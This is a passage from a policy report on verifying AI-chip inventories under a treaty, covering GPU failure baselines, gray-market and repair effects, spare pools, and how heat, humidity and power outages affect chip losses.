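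The two sources also suggest how many cards Oak Ridge removed before they failed. The survival data include 19,319 cards installed before 2016. If the 9,188 older cards still running in July 2017 were all among them, Oak Ridge had removed about 10,100 by then. At most 4,220 of these had failed in either of the two recorded ways, so at least 5,900 were removed without such a failure. Some may have had other faults, but many probably still worked.

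This was sensible maintenance, because a card that fails during a job can waste the work of thousands of others. But of everything described here, it would worry an inspector most, because an operator with a defect confirmed by the maker would have thousands of working chips to take out of service at once, and could divert some of them under cover of the recall. A failure baseline doesn't address this risk, but an inspector can do so by counting each removed chip as working until they have seen it.

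Nvidia used a model based on age, heat exposure and location to choose which cards to replace. At the peak, the cards it had picked out accounted for over 90% of actual failures. That figure is less impressive if the list was long, as it may have been, since Oak Ridge replaced half the machine. A similar model could help an inspector, because real wear-out should be concentrated in the oldest and hottest positions, and reported failures spread evenly across a hall would look odd. But a cheat who knew the pattern could remove chips from the hot positions and report them as failed.

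### How a card's position changed its lifetime

Each Titan cabinet had three stacked cages, and cold air entered at the bottom. In one set of readings, Tiwari and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage were on average more than 10°F (about 6°C) hotter than those in the bottom cage. Double-bit errors were more common at the top even in the early years.

Min and colleagues measured the effect of a card's position on its lifetime using the 19,319 older cards. Of these, 3,093 failed first with a double-bit error and 1,127 by going "off the bus", meaning the server's processor lost its connection to the GPU. Both kinds of failure were most common at around 3.5 years. According to their model's coefficients, cards in the bottom cage lasted about 1.95 times as long before going off the bus as cards in the top cage, and about 1.8 times as long before a double-bit error.

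Because wear-out was so steep, annual failure rates differed by far more than lifetimes did. With k = 5, a 1.95-fold difference in lifetime means that top-cage cards went off the bus at about 1.95⁵, or 28, times the rate of bottom-cage cards of the same age, even though they were the same model, in the same machine and under the same operator. A baseline adjusted only for the hall's average temperature would miss this difference. Chip temperature would be a better measure.

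*Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), one of several later papers to use the same records, studies only off-the-bus failures and finds almost the same ratio between the bottom and top cages, 1.9. In some cabinets more than 15% of the cards failed this way, against 6% overall. Cabinets near each other had similar rates, which suggests that room temperature mattered too. Cabinets linked by cable also had similar rates, perhaps because the scheduling software gave them similar work. If so, workload explains part of the apparent effect of position.

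*SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses a neural network that does not assume a Weibull curve. It too predicts the highest risk in the top cage and the lowest in the bottom one. For three example cards, it predicts that off-the-bus failures become more common relative to double-bit errors between about 2.5 and 3.5 years. The mix of faults an honest operator reports may therefore change as its chips age.

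The agreement between these papers gives some confidence in the statistics, but they all analyze one machine with one defect. They are also all weakened by the way Oak Ridge replaced cards early. It chose them partly by age, position and past failures, so the cards it removed were more likely to fail than those that stayed. The 2025 paper assumes that removals had nothing to do with location, so survival in the top cage was probably worse than the simple curves suggest. *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025) instead models the laboratory as planning ahead when it replaced cards, which is closer to what it did.

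Within a cage, two of the four positions in each slot had noticeably shorter lifetimes, but it is unclear whether they sit above or below the other two. The 2025 paper places them above, which fits an explanation based on heat, while Min and colleagues place them below.

### Evidence that AI chips last for many years

Titan's failures came from a fault in one product, so they don't show that today's AI chips will start to fail in their third year. The popular claim that AI chips last "three years at most" is poorly sourced. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces it to an anonymous investor's post quoting an anonymous Google engineer, apparently from a paid interview.

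Cloud companies' statements suggest the opposite. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud withdrew Nvidia's P100 only in September 2026, nine years after its launch, and not because the chips had stopped working.

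These statements are weak evidence for a baseline failure rate because they concern servers and services, and an operator can keep a server running by replacing its chips. Oak Ridge could have said in 2018 that it had never retired Titan, although it had replaced half the GPUs. The time since a model's launch also overstates the age of any chips the company bought later. A company could truthfully make the same statements whether it lost 1% or 10% of its A100s a year.

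Summit, which succeeded Titan at Oak Ridge, provides better evidence. Zeoli reports that the laboratory ran 27,756 Nvidia V100 GPUs there at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error. On Titan, such an error was the first failure for 16% of the older cards. The same laboratory ran both machines, so operator skill is unlikely to explain the difference. Titan's defective boards are a more plausible explanation, though the chips and cooling also differed. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, a study of Summit by Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, still lists double-bit errors among the least understood problems in supercomputer reliability.

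Even on Titan, well-cooled cards often lasted for years. Goedecke reads the survival curves in Ostrouchov and colleagues as showing that over 95% of cards in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, survival there was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst. Those figures correspond to average failure rates of under 2% a year and at most about 8% a year, respectively.

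AI chips can probably run for six years or more with few permanent failures, but a bad batch can appear without warning. Titan's early failure rate of 0.28% a year was about as low as the 0.36% replacement rate for Delta's A100s. Titan's problems began after about two and a half years, which is about as long as Delta's A100 records cover. A few years with few failures therefore don't rule out a similar defect, and an inspectorate would need a way to revise its baseline failure rate quickly when one appears.

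### What gray-market origin could add

Gray-market chips are bought outside the maker's authorized channels, usually without a warranty or official service. Operators in countries under export controls are the most likely to depend on them. There are good reasons to expect these chips to fail more often, but the reasons below are inferred from how authorized chips fail rather than from measurements of gray-market ones.

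Prior use is probably the most important factor. If a dealer sells a two-year-old chip as new, then two years later the inspector's register will show its age as two years when it is really four. If the chip wears out as steeply as Titan's did, it would then fail at 16 times the expected rate. Without wear-out, the error would matter much less, and a used chip might be more reliable than a new one because it has already survived the period of early failures. In either case, an adjusted baseline should use the date of manufacture, which the maker can look up, rather than the date of installation.

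Used chips may also be less reliable, because operators tend to get rid of the hardware they trust least. A recall like Titan's would put thousands of suspect cards on the market while they still worked. An authorized customer can stress-test new cards and return the bad ones, as Oak Ridge did. A buyer who obtained chips illegally can still test them but may have nobody to return them to, which is a reason to keep marginal ones in service.

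Rough handling could do further damage, especially to the parts around the chip. Ostrouchov and colleagues report that Titan's GPUs needed three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. A dealer who moves a chip to another board, or ships a heavy server without proper packing, could introduce similar faults. An operator without official support may also miss driver and firmware updates, like the patch that fixed the main cause of failed jobs on Meta's larger cluster.

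Counterfeits should affect the buyer more than the failure baseline. A fake that can't produce a valid attestation never enters the register as a working chip, so it can't later be recorded as a failure, and neither can a genuine chip that is dead on arrival. An inspector therefore should not use the share of a shipment that was defective as an annual failure rate. Refurbished chips are harder to allow for, because a genuine chip on a badly repaired board could attest normally for months and then fail.

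The more gray-market chips a state has, the higher its baseline of expected failures. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary chips fail at 2% a year and gray-market ones at 6%. A state with 100,000 chips, a fifth of them gray-market, should expect 1,600 + 1,200 = 2,800 failures a year. If the inspector assumed that all the chips were ordinary, the baseline would be 2,000, and the other 800 failures would look like concealed removals. But if the inspector accepted a false claim that two-fifths of the chips were gray-market, the baseline would be 3,600, and the state could hide 800 removals.

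Inspectors could confirm that a chip came through unofficial channels by checking the maker's sales records, which should show who first bought it and when. The records would reveal little about how the chip's previous owners treated it. The check would also expose the smugglers, so a state might prefer to give up the extra allowance for gray-market chips. Inspectors could more safely base that allowance on their own examinations of failed gray-market chips, collected over several years.

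When a state makes its own chips, such as Huawei's Ascend accelerators in China, nearly all the users of a model may be in that state. The state would then also control the peers whose records set the adjusted baseline, and they could all over-report failures together. The inspector could not distinguish this from a real defect in the model by the counts alone, because no outside operator would have the same boards. The inspector would have to examine the failed chips or independently test a sample of new ones.

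## How export controls on parts and service lengthen each absence

A gray-market chip that breaks may also stay missing for longer than other chips, because its owner usually can't return it to the maker for a replacement. How often chips fail and how long they stay missing are separate quantities, and a simple approximation links them:

chips missing at one time = chips in service × annual failure rate × repair time in years

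Repair time ends when a working chip is in the failed chip's place, so it can be a few hours if the operator has a spare, even if repairing the failed chip takes months. Suppose three operators each have 100,000 chips that fail at 9% a year, about the combined rate of interruptions from GPUs and their memory in the Llama 3 training run.

| Supply of replacements | New failures per month | Chips missing at one time |
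|---|---|---|
| Replacement in 3 days | 750 | About 74 |
| Repair in 90 days | 750 | About 2,200 |
| No repair or replacement | 750 at first | About 9,000 after a year, and rising |

(The last figure is really about 8,600, because a dead chip can't fail again. After three years it would be about 23,700.)

If two operators' chips fail at the same rate, an inspector can use the same baseline for new failures at both, even if one replaces failed chips in three days and the other waits 90 days for repairs. But if the inspector based the expected number of chips missing at any one time on three-day replacements, the second operator would have 30 times that number.

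Long repairs also make cheating easier. Suppose an operator wants to keep 1,000 working chips out of monitoring at all times, and returns each one when its supposed repair is over. If repairs take three days, it has to report about 122,000 false failures a year, more than one for every chip it owns. If repairs take 90 days, it has to report only about 4,100 a year. An operator that never gets replacements has to report only 1,000 false failures in total.

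An inspector should therefore count both new failures and missing chips, and needs to know the true repair time. With 9,000 failures a year, an error of 40 days in the assumed repair time changes the expected number of missing chips by nearly 1,000. Chance matters far less, because if failures are independent, the standard deviation of the 2,200 missing chips is only about 47.

### The repair trade in Shenzhen

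Some operators under export controls do get their chips repaired. A July 2025 Reuters article, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, reported that about a dozen small companies were repairing advanced Nvidia chips. The figure came from two of these companies in Shenzhen, which mostly handled H100s. The United States had banned sales of the H100 to China before its launch, so the chips must have arrived unofficially.

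One firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. The new company its owners set up for this work could repair up to 500 chips a month, had a test room with space for 256 servers, and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It could repair up to 200 chips a month and charged about 10% of the original price. The work included testing software, repairing fans, finding faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

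Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, according to the article. In other countries it usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. An Nvidia spokesperson called the use of restricted products without official support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", though the demand for repairs suggests that many Chinese operators find it workable.

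These figures can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many restricted chips are in use in China. Together, the two firms could repair up to 8,400 chips a year. That would be 8.4% of a fleet of 100,000, but only 1.9% of 450,000, an estimate Tavenner cites for the number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws one to two kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips, and 8,400 repairs would be about 1% or less.

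The number of repairs is just as uncertain. The firms that gave figures reported their maximum capacity, not the number of chips they fixed. Some of those chips may also have broken long before. The other ten or so gave none. If all twelve firms averaged 350 repairs a month, the total would be about 50,000 a year, or 11% of 450,000 chips.

Industry sources also told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. If that range is the mean time to failure, 20% to 50% of chips would need repair each year, far above the replacement rates at any site with good records. The sources may be describing only the chips that repairers see. Those chips would all fit the description even if only one chip in twenty ever broke, as long as it broke between its second and fifth year.

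Reuters doesn't give turnaround times, which an inspector would need most. Repair times may also change, because workshops can fill up. If 750 chips in a fleet fail each month and the workshops can fix 700, the backlog grows by 600 chips a year and each new arrival waits longer than the last. If a bad batch doubled the failures, the backlog would grow by 9,600 chips in a year.

### What US rules allow

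The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of AI chips and of the parts and service that keep them running. As of December 2026, the parts and service it allows for an exported chip depend mainly on whether the chip reached its present owner lawfully.

For a lawful chip, a supplier can often send parts without a new license. The eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* allows one-for-one replacement of parts. The old part must be destroyed or promptly returned to the supplier, and the new one may not improve the equipment's performance. A supplier can't ship spares for future use, except to refill a stock that came with the original equipment under an authorization.

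The exemption also covers replacing whole items that are defective, but not whole equipment that has worn out through normal use. It does allow worn parts to be replaced, so an operator whose server chip has worn out might get a new one if the chip counts as a part of the server, but be refused if it counts as equipment in its own right.

A separate exemption, TSU, covers operating software and updates, presumably including firmware. Both exemptions require that the equipment was lawfully shipped and is still in lawful use, according to *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's note on the 2022 controls. BIS's *License Exceptions* shows that in December 2025 both were among the few exemptions open to advanced AI chips going to China. They are probably still available. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) amended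 that part of the regulations on November 19, 2026, but its official summary mentions no change to repairs, parts or software updates.

Some chips in China should qualify for replacement parts without a separate license. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. A100s that Chinese companies bought before the 2022 ban may also qualify, although Reuters' account implies that Nvidia does not service them. BIS can also remove this option for any licensed chip by stating in the license that replacements need their own license.

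US export rules bar parts and service for smuggled chips. BIS's *General Prohibitions* forbids anyone to sell, use, store or "otherwise service" an item that they know was exported in violation of the rules, and no exemption applies. BIS could still license particular repairs, so if a treaty brought smuggled chips onto the register, the United States could probably allow their maintenance without changing the regulations.

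Operators outside China can also lose support. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a license for advanced chips wherever the companies are located. It added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using or servicing chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* says this gives operators some comfort, but the guidance does not define "bona fide operators", and BIS can withdraw the assurance at any time.

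The November rule also gives data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in BIS's measure of processing performance, and it works out at about 760 H100s. A data center in Malaysia that bought its chips legally could therefore lose its supply of replacements, and its repairs would take longer even if its equipment, staff and honesty hadn't changed.

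### What happened to aircraft without parts

Russian aviation is a useful comparison because its losses are publicly visible. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying Russia with parts and service after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Wings Still Clipped?* (Salisbury, 2025) finds that Russia has kept its military and civilian aircraft flying, with limited success, by making substitutes, buying parts illicitly and working with foreign partners.

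Far more aircraft are now out of service. In summer 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft (19%) at Russia's 11 largest airlines were not flying, according to figures from the newspaper Kommersant in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). The share varied widely between airlines. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that the state-controlled Aeroflot Group kept most of its fleet flying, while nearly 30% of aircraft at the other large airlines were grounded. At S7, the largest private airline, the share was about 32%, mostly because of engine problems on Airbus jets. Airlines with full access to parts have also grounded Airbus jets over engine defects, so sanctions may not explain all of S7's groundings.

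Longer repairs could ground a larger share of a fleet without any increase in faults. If every aircraft went out of service once a year for two weeks, 4% of the fleet would be grounded at any time. If each repair took ten weeks, the share would be 19%.

Faults seem to have increased, but it is unclear by how much. Russian airlines had more than 800 equipment malfunctions that led to cancellations or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, up from just over 200 in the same period of 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The exiled news outlet Novaya Gazeta Europe calculated these totals from a channel that monitors aviation incidents. Its earlier analysis, *Flying blind* (2023), found that incidents had doubled during 2023 although there were fewer flights.

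JACDEC, a company that compiles air safety data, has much lower counts: an average of 66 incidents a year since 2022, and just over 60 in 2025 by October. These figures show a clear rise after the invasion but no fourfold jump in 2025. The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as It Seems?* (2026) reports that JACDEC's chief executive attributes part of the rise to more transparent public sources. Better reporting can therefore make sanctions seem to cause more failures than they do, much as new health checks raised the recorded failure rate in Meta's clusters.

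Iran has been under sanctions for longer, and analysts still disagree about the cause of its poor safety record. The American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight* (2024) argues that difficulty getting spare parts has made maintenance harder and affected safety. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions* blames mismanagement and corruption instead. Both could be right, and accident totals can't distinguish between the two explanations, because bad management and parts shortages both leave airlines flying old, poorly maintained planes.

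For chips, the aviation record is better evidence about the length of absences than about the failure rate. Aircraft need a steady supply of new parts to prevent failures, but a chip depends on few parts that wear out on a schedule, mainly the fans and pumps in its server. An embargo would therefore mostly delay a chip's return after it fails. The failure rate could still rise somewhat if the operator missed firmware updates or kept suspect chips in service because it couldn't replace them.

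The comparison also suggests that a single allowance for all sanctioned operators would be wrong, because Aeroflot and S7 faced the same embargo with very different results. An inspector who applied the 19% average to every Russian airline would have given Aeroflot a far larger allowance than it needed and accused S7.

### Who should answer for the gaps

If the United States refuses to replace a Chinese operator's dead chips, the empty places in the racks would be weak evidence of cheating, because an honest operator without replacements would have thousands of chips missing too. China could also say that the United States caused the absences and can't fairly use them as evidence. And a state that could create suspicion by tightening its export controls might be tempted to do so when it wanted a reason to accuse a rival.

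The United States could reply that anyone who buys smuggled chips knows that they come without a warranty. If inspectors granted a larger allowance for absences of such chips, operators who had evaded the controls could hide more chips than those who had obeyed them. A diverted chip is also equally dangerous whoever caused the shortage of parts. A government under sanctions can blame the sanctions for its own poor maintenance, as the argument over Iran's airlines shows, and outsiders will find the claim hard to check.

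The reply is weaker for chips that an operator bought legally and that later lost support because US rules changed, since that operator did not choose to go without service. An adjusted baseline could allow longer repair times for these chips without rewarding smuggling, because the maker's sales records and the date of the rule change would show which ones qualify.

An inspector can settle much of the disagreement by asking to see the dead chip. A lack of parts explains why its place in the rack is still empty, but not why the operator can't show the chip. The inspector could therefore excuse the length of an absence and still insist on seeing the chip, and the state that withheld the parts could fairly object only if the operator failed to present it.

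Inspections would have to cover repair workshops, because a failed chip may be in Shenzhen for repair instead of in the data center. Reuters' sources would not give their names because they feared attention from US or Chinese authorities, and they would be unlikely to welcome inspectors whose records might reach US prosecutors. The parties would probably have to agree not to use inspection records to enforce export controls, which the United States might find hard to accept while smuggling continues.

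### Supervised spare pools

A treaty could instead shorten the absences. Inspectors would hold working spares in a sealed store inside each state. When a chip failed, the operator would hand it to the inspectors, who would check that it was the registered chip and replace it with a spare of the same model. The number of chips in use would never exceed the number registered, and repair time would fall to a few days, even for an operator that the maker refuses to serve.

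The US exemption for replacement parts already works similarly. The supplier sends one part for each dead one, and someone has to destroy or return the old part. This condition would matter even more under a treaty. Repairers in Shenzhen can revive a broken GPU for a few thousand dollars, so an operator that kept its dead chip after receiving a spare might soon have two working chips but only one on the register. The inspectors would have to keep the dead chip or certify its destruction.

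The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a different kind of supervised pool, made up of centrifuges Iran already had. In November 2013 Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1s, its basic model. After the deal took effect in 2016, it kept 5,060 installed and put the rest in storage, but it could take machines out to replace failed or damaged ones, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. The IAEA monitored the store continuously. For ten years Iran could not make more IR-1s unless fewer than 500 remained in storage.

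This arrangement needed no foreign supplier, because the spares were machines that Iran already owned and had agreed to stop using. An AI agreement that required states to switch off some of their chips could provide spares in the same way. China could then draw on its own surplus instead of needing new chips from the United States. An agreement that only froze the number of chips would not create a surplus, so the spares would have to come from somewhere else.

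Iran's more advanced centrifuges illustrate the risk of basing replacements on a state's claims about breakage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* warned that Iran could seek to build far more rotor assemblies for them by claiming that a high breakage rate required it. A one-for-one exchange limits this risk, because the operator gets nothing until it hands over a dead machine. For chips, inspectors would still have to make sure that the dead chip was not a replica or scrap bought for the exchange.

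The size of the pool depends on the failure rate and how often someone refills it:

spares needed = expected failures between deliveries + a margin for chance

With 100,000 chips, a 9% annual failure rate and a delivery every 90 days, about 2,200 chips would be expected to fail between deliveries. Adding three standard deviations, about 140 chips, brings the pool to around 2,360 spares. At Delta's replacement rate of 0.45%, about 140 spares would be enough. The inspectorate would therefore still need a failure baseline, but an error in it would make the pool too large or too small rather than lead to a false accusation. A defect like Titan's would empty any pool of this size. A pool for an old model that the maker no longer produces would also be hard to refill.

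A state could seize a store of working spare chips, but the store adds little to the danger as long as cameras and seals reveal a theft quickly. A state that seized 2,360 H100s could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about five days. If it were willing to do that openly, however, it could also seize the 100,000 chips in its data centers. Keeping most of the spares in a third country would reduce the risk further, though each replacement would take a few more days.

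Governments that impose export controls may have a more fundamental objection to a pool of spares, which is that it would keep their rivals' computing power constant when they want it to decline. In the 9% example, refusing replacements would remove about 9,000 working chips from a rival's fleet in a year. It would also give inspectors that many more absences to check, and give the operator a strong reason to buy parts and chips on the gray market, as Russia has done for its aircraft. A state that cares more about verifying the agreement than about shrinking the rival's fleet should prefer to supply the spares.

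Negotiators have made exceptions of this kind before. The November 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran let suppliers provide and install spare parts for Iranian civil aircraft and carry out safety inspections and repairs, as Khanlari reported for the NATO Association of Canada. Aircraft parts don't help anyone enrich uranium, so that concession was easier to make than one on AI chips would be.

Once a pool of spares was running, the inspector could allow every state the same short repair time. An operator with a spare available nearby could no longer blame export controls for leaving a place empty for two months.

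## How hot climates and unreliable grids affect chips

If power or cooling fails, thousands of chips can stop responding at once, even if the operator is fully stocked with spares. Hot countries and countries with weak grids seem likely to have more of these losses. But the weather and the grid affect chips only through cooling and power equipment that the operator chooses and maintains, and that equipment can matter more than the country.

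### From outdoor air to the chip

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away, and the building's cooling plant releases it outdoors. *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of plant using records from nine Microsoft data centers. Chillers work like large refrigerators and hold the hall's temperature and humidity steady in any weather. Some sites rely on cooling towers, which evaporate water, and switch on chillers only when the towers can't cope. The cheapest option is free cooling, in which fans blow filtered outdoor air through the hall. It cost about $0.70 per watt to build, against $2.50 for chillers, but the hall's temperature and humidity then vary with the weather.

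One Microsoft site with chillers stayed at 27°C and 50% relative humidity. A free-cooled site averaged 24.5°C, though its temperature and humidity varied widely. The site with chillers was warmer because its operators had chosen a high setting. A desert state can likewise keep its halls as cool as a Nordic state's if it pays for the equipment and electricity.

Hot weather reduces a data center's spare cooling capacity, because a chiller has to push heat into the outdoor air and so works harder and delivers less on a hot day. If one of five chillers breaks in a mild week, the other four may cope, but in a heatwave they may not. *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half of the world's data center capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress. That figure measures exposure to these hazards and doesn't show how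 often failures occur. Cooling can also fail for reasons unrelated to climate. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) describes a maintenance mistake in late 2025 that caused a chiller failure at a site run by CyrusOne and stopped trading systems at the exchange company CME for 11 hours.

Inside the hall, a chip's temperature depends on its place in the server and on whether air or liquid cools it. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found temperature differences of up to 27% between front and rear GPUs in a cluster of Nvidia H200s. In *ClusterBench* (2026), 384 water-cooled H100s had a median temperature of 53°C with little spread, while the temperatures of 304 air-cooled A100s varied widely. The hotter A100s also ran slower, because chips lower their clock speed to avoid overheating. Mild overheating therefore slows chips before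 it makes them fail, and a slowed chip can keep attesting.

In a well-run data center, heat rarely stops a chip outright. Salpekar and colleagues ran a job on about 32,000 GPUs and attributed only one interruption, 0.2% of the total, to the thermal interface or temperature sensor. Heat may also have contributed to memory faults, which they counted separately.

### The Arrhenius formula

Engineers often estimate the effect of heat with the Arrhenius formula. It gives the factor by which a heat-driven fault becomes more common when a part runs at a higher temperature:

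factor = e^[(Eₐ ÷ k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, which describes how sensitive the fault is to heat. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, going from 65°C to 75°C gives

(0.7 ÷ 0.0000862) × (1/338.15 − 1/348.15) ≈ 0.69, and e^0.69 ≈ 1.99

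so the fault becomes about twice as common.

An inspector should not use this result to double a state's failure baseline. The formula uses the temperature of the part, not the outdoor air. The result also depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.3 electronvolts, the same 10 degrees would raise the rate by only a third. The formula also covers only faults caused by heat. If these make up a fifth of an operator's failures and the total rate is 4% a year, doubling them raises the total to 4.8%.

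Short hot spells add even less. The usual method weights each temperature by the time spent at it. A chip that runs at 75°C for two weeks and at 65°C for the rest of the year would have about 4% more heat-driven faults than one that stayed at 65°C. If many chips fail during a heatwave, a cooling or power failure is a more likely cause than every chip running slightly warm.

### What field studies found

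Field data mostly show a weaker effect than the formula predicts. In *Temperature Management in Data Centers* (2012), El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues studied disks and memory at Google, memory and whole servers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and replaced parts at SciNet, a Canadian supercomputing center. Below 50°C, disk failures rose roughly linearly with temperature instead of exponentially, and the rise per degree was small. They found no evidence that hotter memory needed replacing more often or that hotter servers had more outages.

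Changes in temperature seemed to matter more than how hot the servers ran. In one Los Alamos cluster, the half of the servers with the most variable temperatures had significantly more outages than the other half, while the hotter and cooler halves did not differ. Repeated heating and cooling makes materials expand and contract at different rates, which can crack solder joints. A site whose cooling keeps failing and recovering could therefore damage hardware more than one that is always warm. But Manousakis and colleagues found no evidence that varying temperature harmed disks, so the effect may depend on the component.

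El-Sayed and colleagues also give a reason to distrust simple adjustments for temperature. Memory errors seemed to rise with temperature on one of Google's hardware platforms and fall on another. When the researchers separated the data by site, most of these trends disappeared, because some sites had more errors at every temperature. A regression on records from many states could mislead an inspector in the same way, so comparing hotter and cooler chips within each site would be safer.

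None of these components was a GPU, and the two large GPU studies had different results. Heat made failures much more likely on Titan, but that machine had defective boards. Oles and colleagues examined 295 double-bit memory errors that occurred on its successor, Summit, between January 2020 and May 2022. They linked the errors to high power use and large swings in power, and found no significant correlation with higher temperatures, even though a few GPUs reached 80°C to 90°C. Summit's GPUs were water-cooled and only 112 of them had these errors, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of heat.

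### Humidity

In the Microsoft data, humidity predicted disk failures better than temperature did. Disks failed at 1.5% to 2.3% a year in the five dry data centers and at 3.1% to 5.4% in the four humid ones. A free-cooled site in a cold region had a rate of only 1.8%, so free cooling alone does not explain the higher rates.

The disks' moving parts are sealed, but their control boards and connectors are open to the air. Faults in these exposed parts made up 66% of disk failures at one humid site and 33% at a dry one, and technicians found corrosion on failed disks. At the humid site, disks failed at four to five times the previous daily rate for about three months in the summer of 2013. Most of the disks that failed were of one model and about a year old. Failures had not risen during that batch's first humid summer, which suggests the corrosion built up over time.

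GPU boards also have exposed connectors, but they are probably at less risk while running because relative humidity falls as air warms. Air at 25°C and 80% relative humidity drops to about 45% when it reaches 35°C. Manousakis and colleagues found that placing disks at the back of the server, where the air is warmer, reduced failures at humid sites. A server that loses power cools down and loses this protection. With liquid cooling, water can also condense on pipes that are colder than the air around them.

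The study also covers far more disks than other components. Ordinary processors failed at only 0.23% a year and memory modules at 0.17%. Microsoft did not disclose where its sites are. Gulf states are building large AI data centers, but public failure records for AI chips in the Gulf or the tropics are scarce, so an inspectorate would have to collect its own before setting an allowance for either climate. It should record humidity inside the hall, since the outside climate is a poor guide to conditions in a hall with chillers.

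An operator may also accept extra failures to save money. Manousakis and colleagues calculated that free cooling was cheaper overall even at the site with the highest disk failure rate, assuming that a new disk cost $100. The calculation would be very different for a chip costing $40,000. If an operator of AI chips chooses free cooling in a humid place anyway, the inspector could reasonably hold it responsible for some of the extra failures.

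### What happens when the power fails

A voltage dip may last only a fraction of a second. Each server's power supply stores enough energy to keep the server running for roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds without input. For anything longer, the data center relies on its uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that takes over at once and usually lasts for minutes. Meanwhile the generators start, and a transfer switch moves the load to them. If any of these steps fails, the servers on the affected circuit lose power and all their chips stop attesting.

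After a power interruption, cooling often takes longer to restore than electricity. Chillers can take several minutes to restart, while the chips run on batteries and keep producing heat. In a densely packed AI hall the temperature can rise quickly, so operators may have to shut down servers that still have power.

In a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, power problems caused 45% of operators' most recent serious outages, down from 54% a year earlier. In a separate survey in early 2026, operators who had suffered major power-related outages could name up to three common causes, and 39% named UPS failures, 34% transfer switches and 28% generators. Donnellan and colleagues at the institute don't expect a grid failure by itself to be the main cause of an outage, because a resilient site has its own power, but they say it exposes weaknesses in the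 backup. In response to one question, 92% of respondents said human error played at least a minor part in their serious outages.

These surveys don't yet cover large AI data centers well, because most of the centers are too new. Some companies built training sites quickly, using designs like those for cryptocurrency mining, with relatively little backup power. This can be sensible, since a training job can resume from its last saved state, but it makes attestation gaps more common even on a reliable grid.

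Most chips should start attesting again when the power returns. Suppose a hall of 20,000 chips loses power for six hours and 60 of them don't resume attesting afterward. The inspector should record one event that caused 20,000 attestation gaps, and 60 possible permanent failures. Counting all 20,000 as failures would use up 25 years of the failure allowance at a 4% annual rate. A treaty could give the operator a deadline, perhaps three days after power returns, to list every chip that still isn't attesting.

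An outage could cause lasting damage in several ways. A surge may destroy a power supply or circuit board, overheating in the hall may damage parts around the chips, and a chip that was already failing may not restart once it is switched off. How often each of these happens to AI chips is unclear, and outage data don't show this because they count interrupted services, not broken chips.

Fires do the clearest lasting harm. In 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility, permanently destroying hundreds of terabytes of data. Data center fires and power failures have doubled since 2024, according to Energy Incident Register data reported in DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*. This does not necessarily mean that each site has become more dangerous, because there are also more data centers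 than in 2024, and Donnellan and colleagues find that the frequency of outages per site is still falling.

### AI computing that wears out its own power supply

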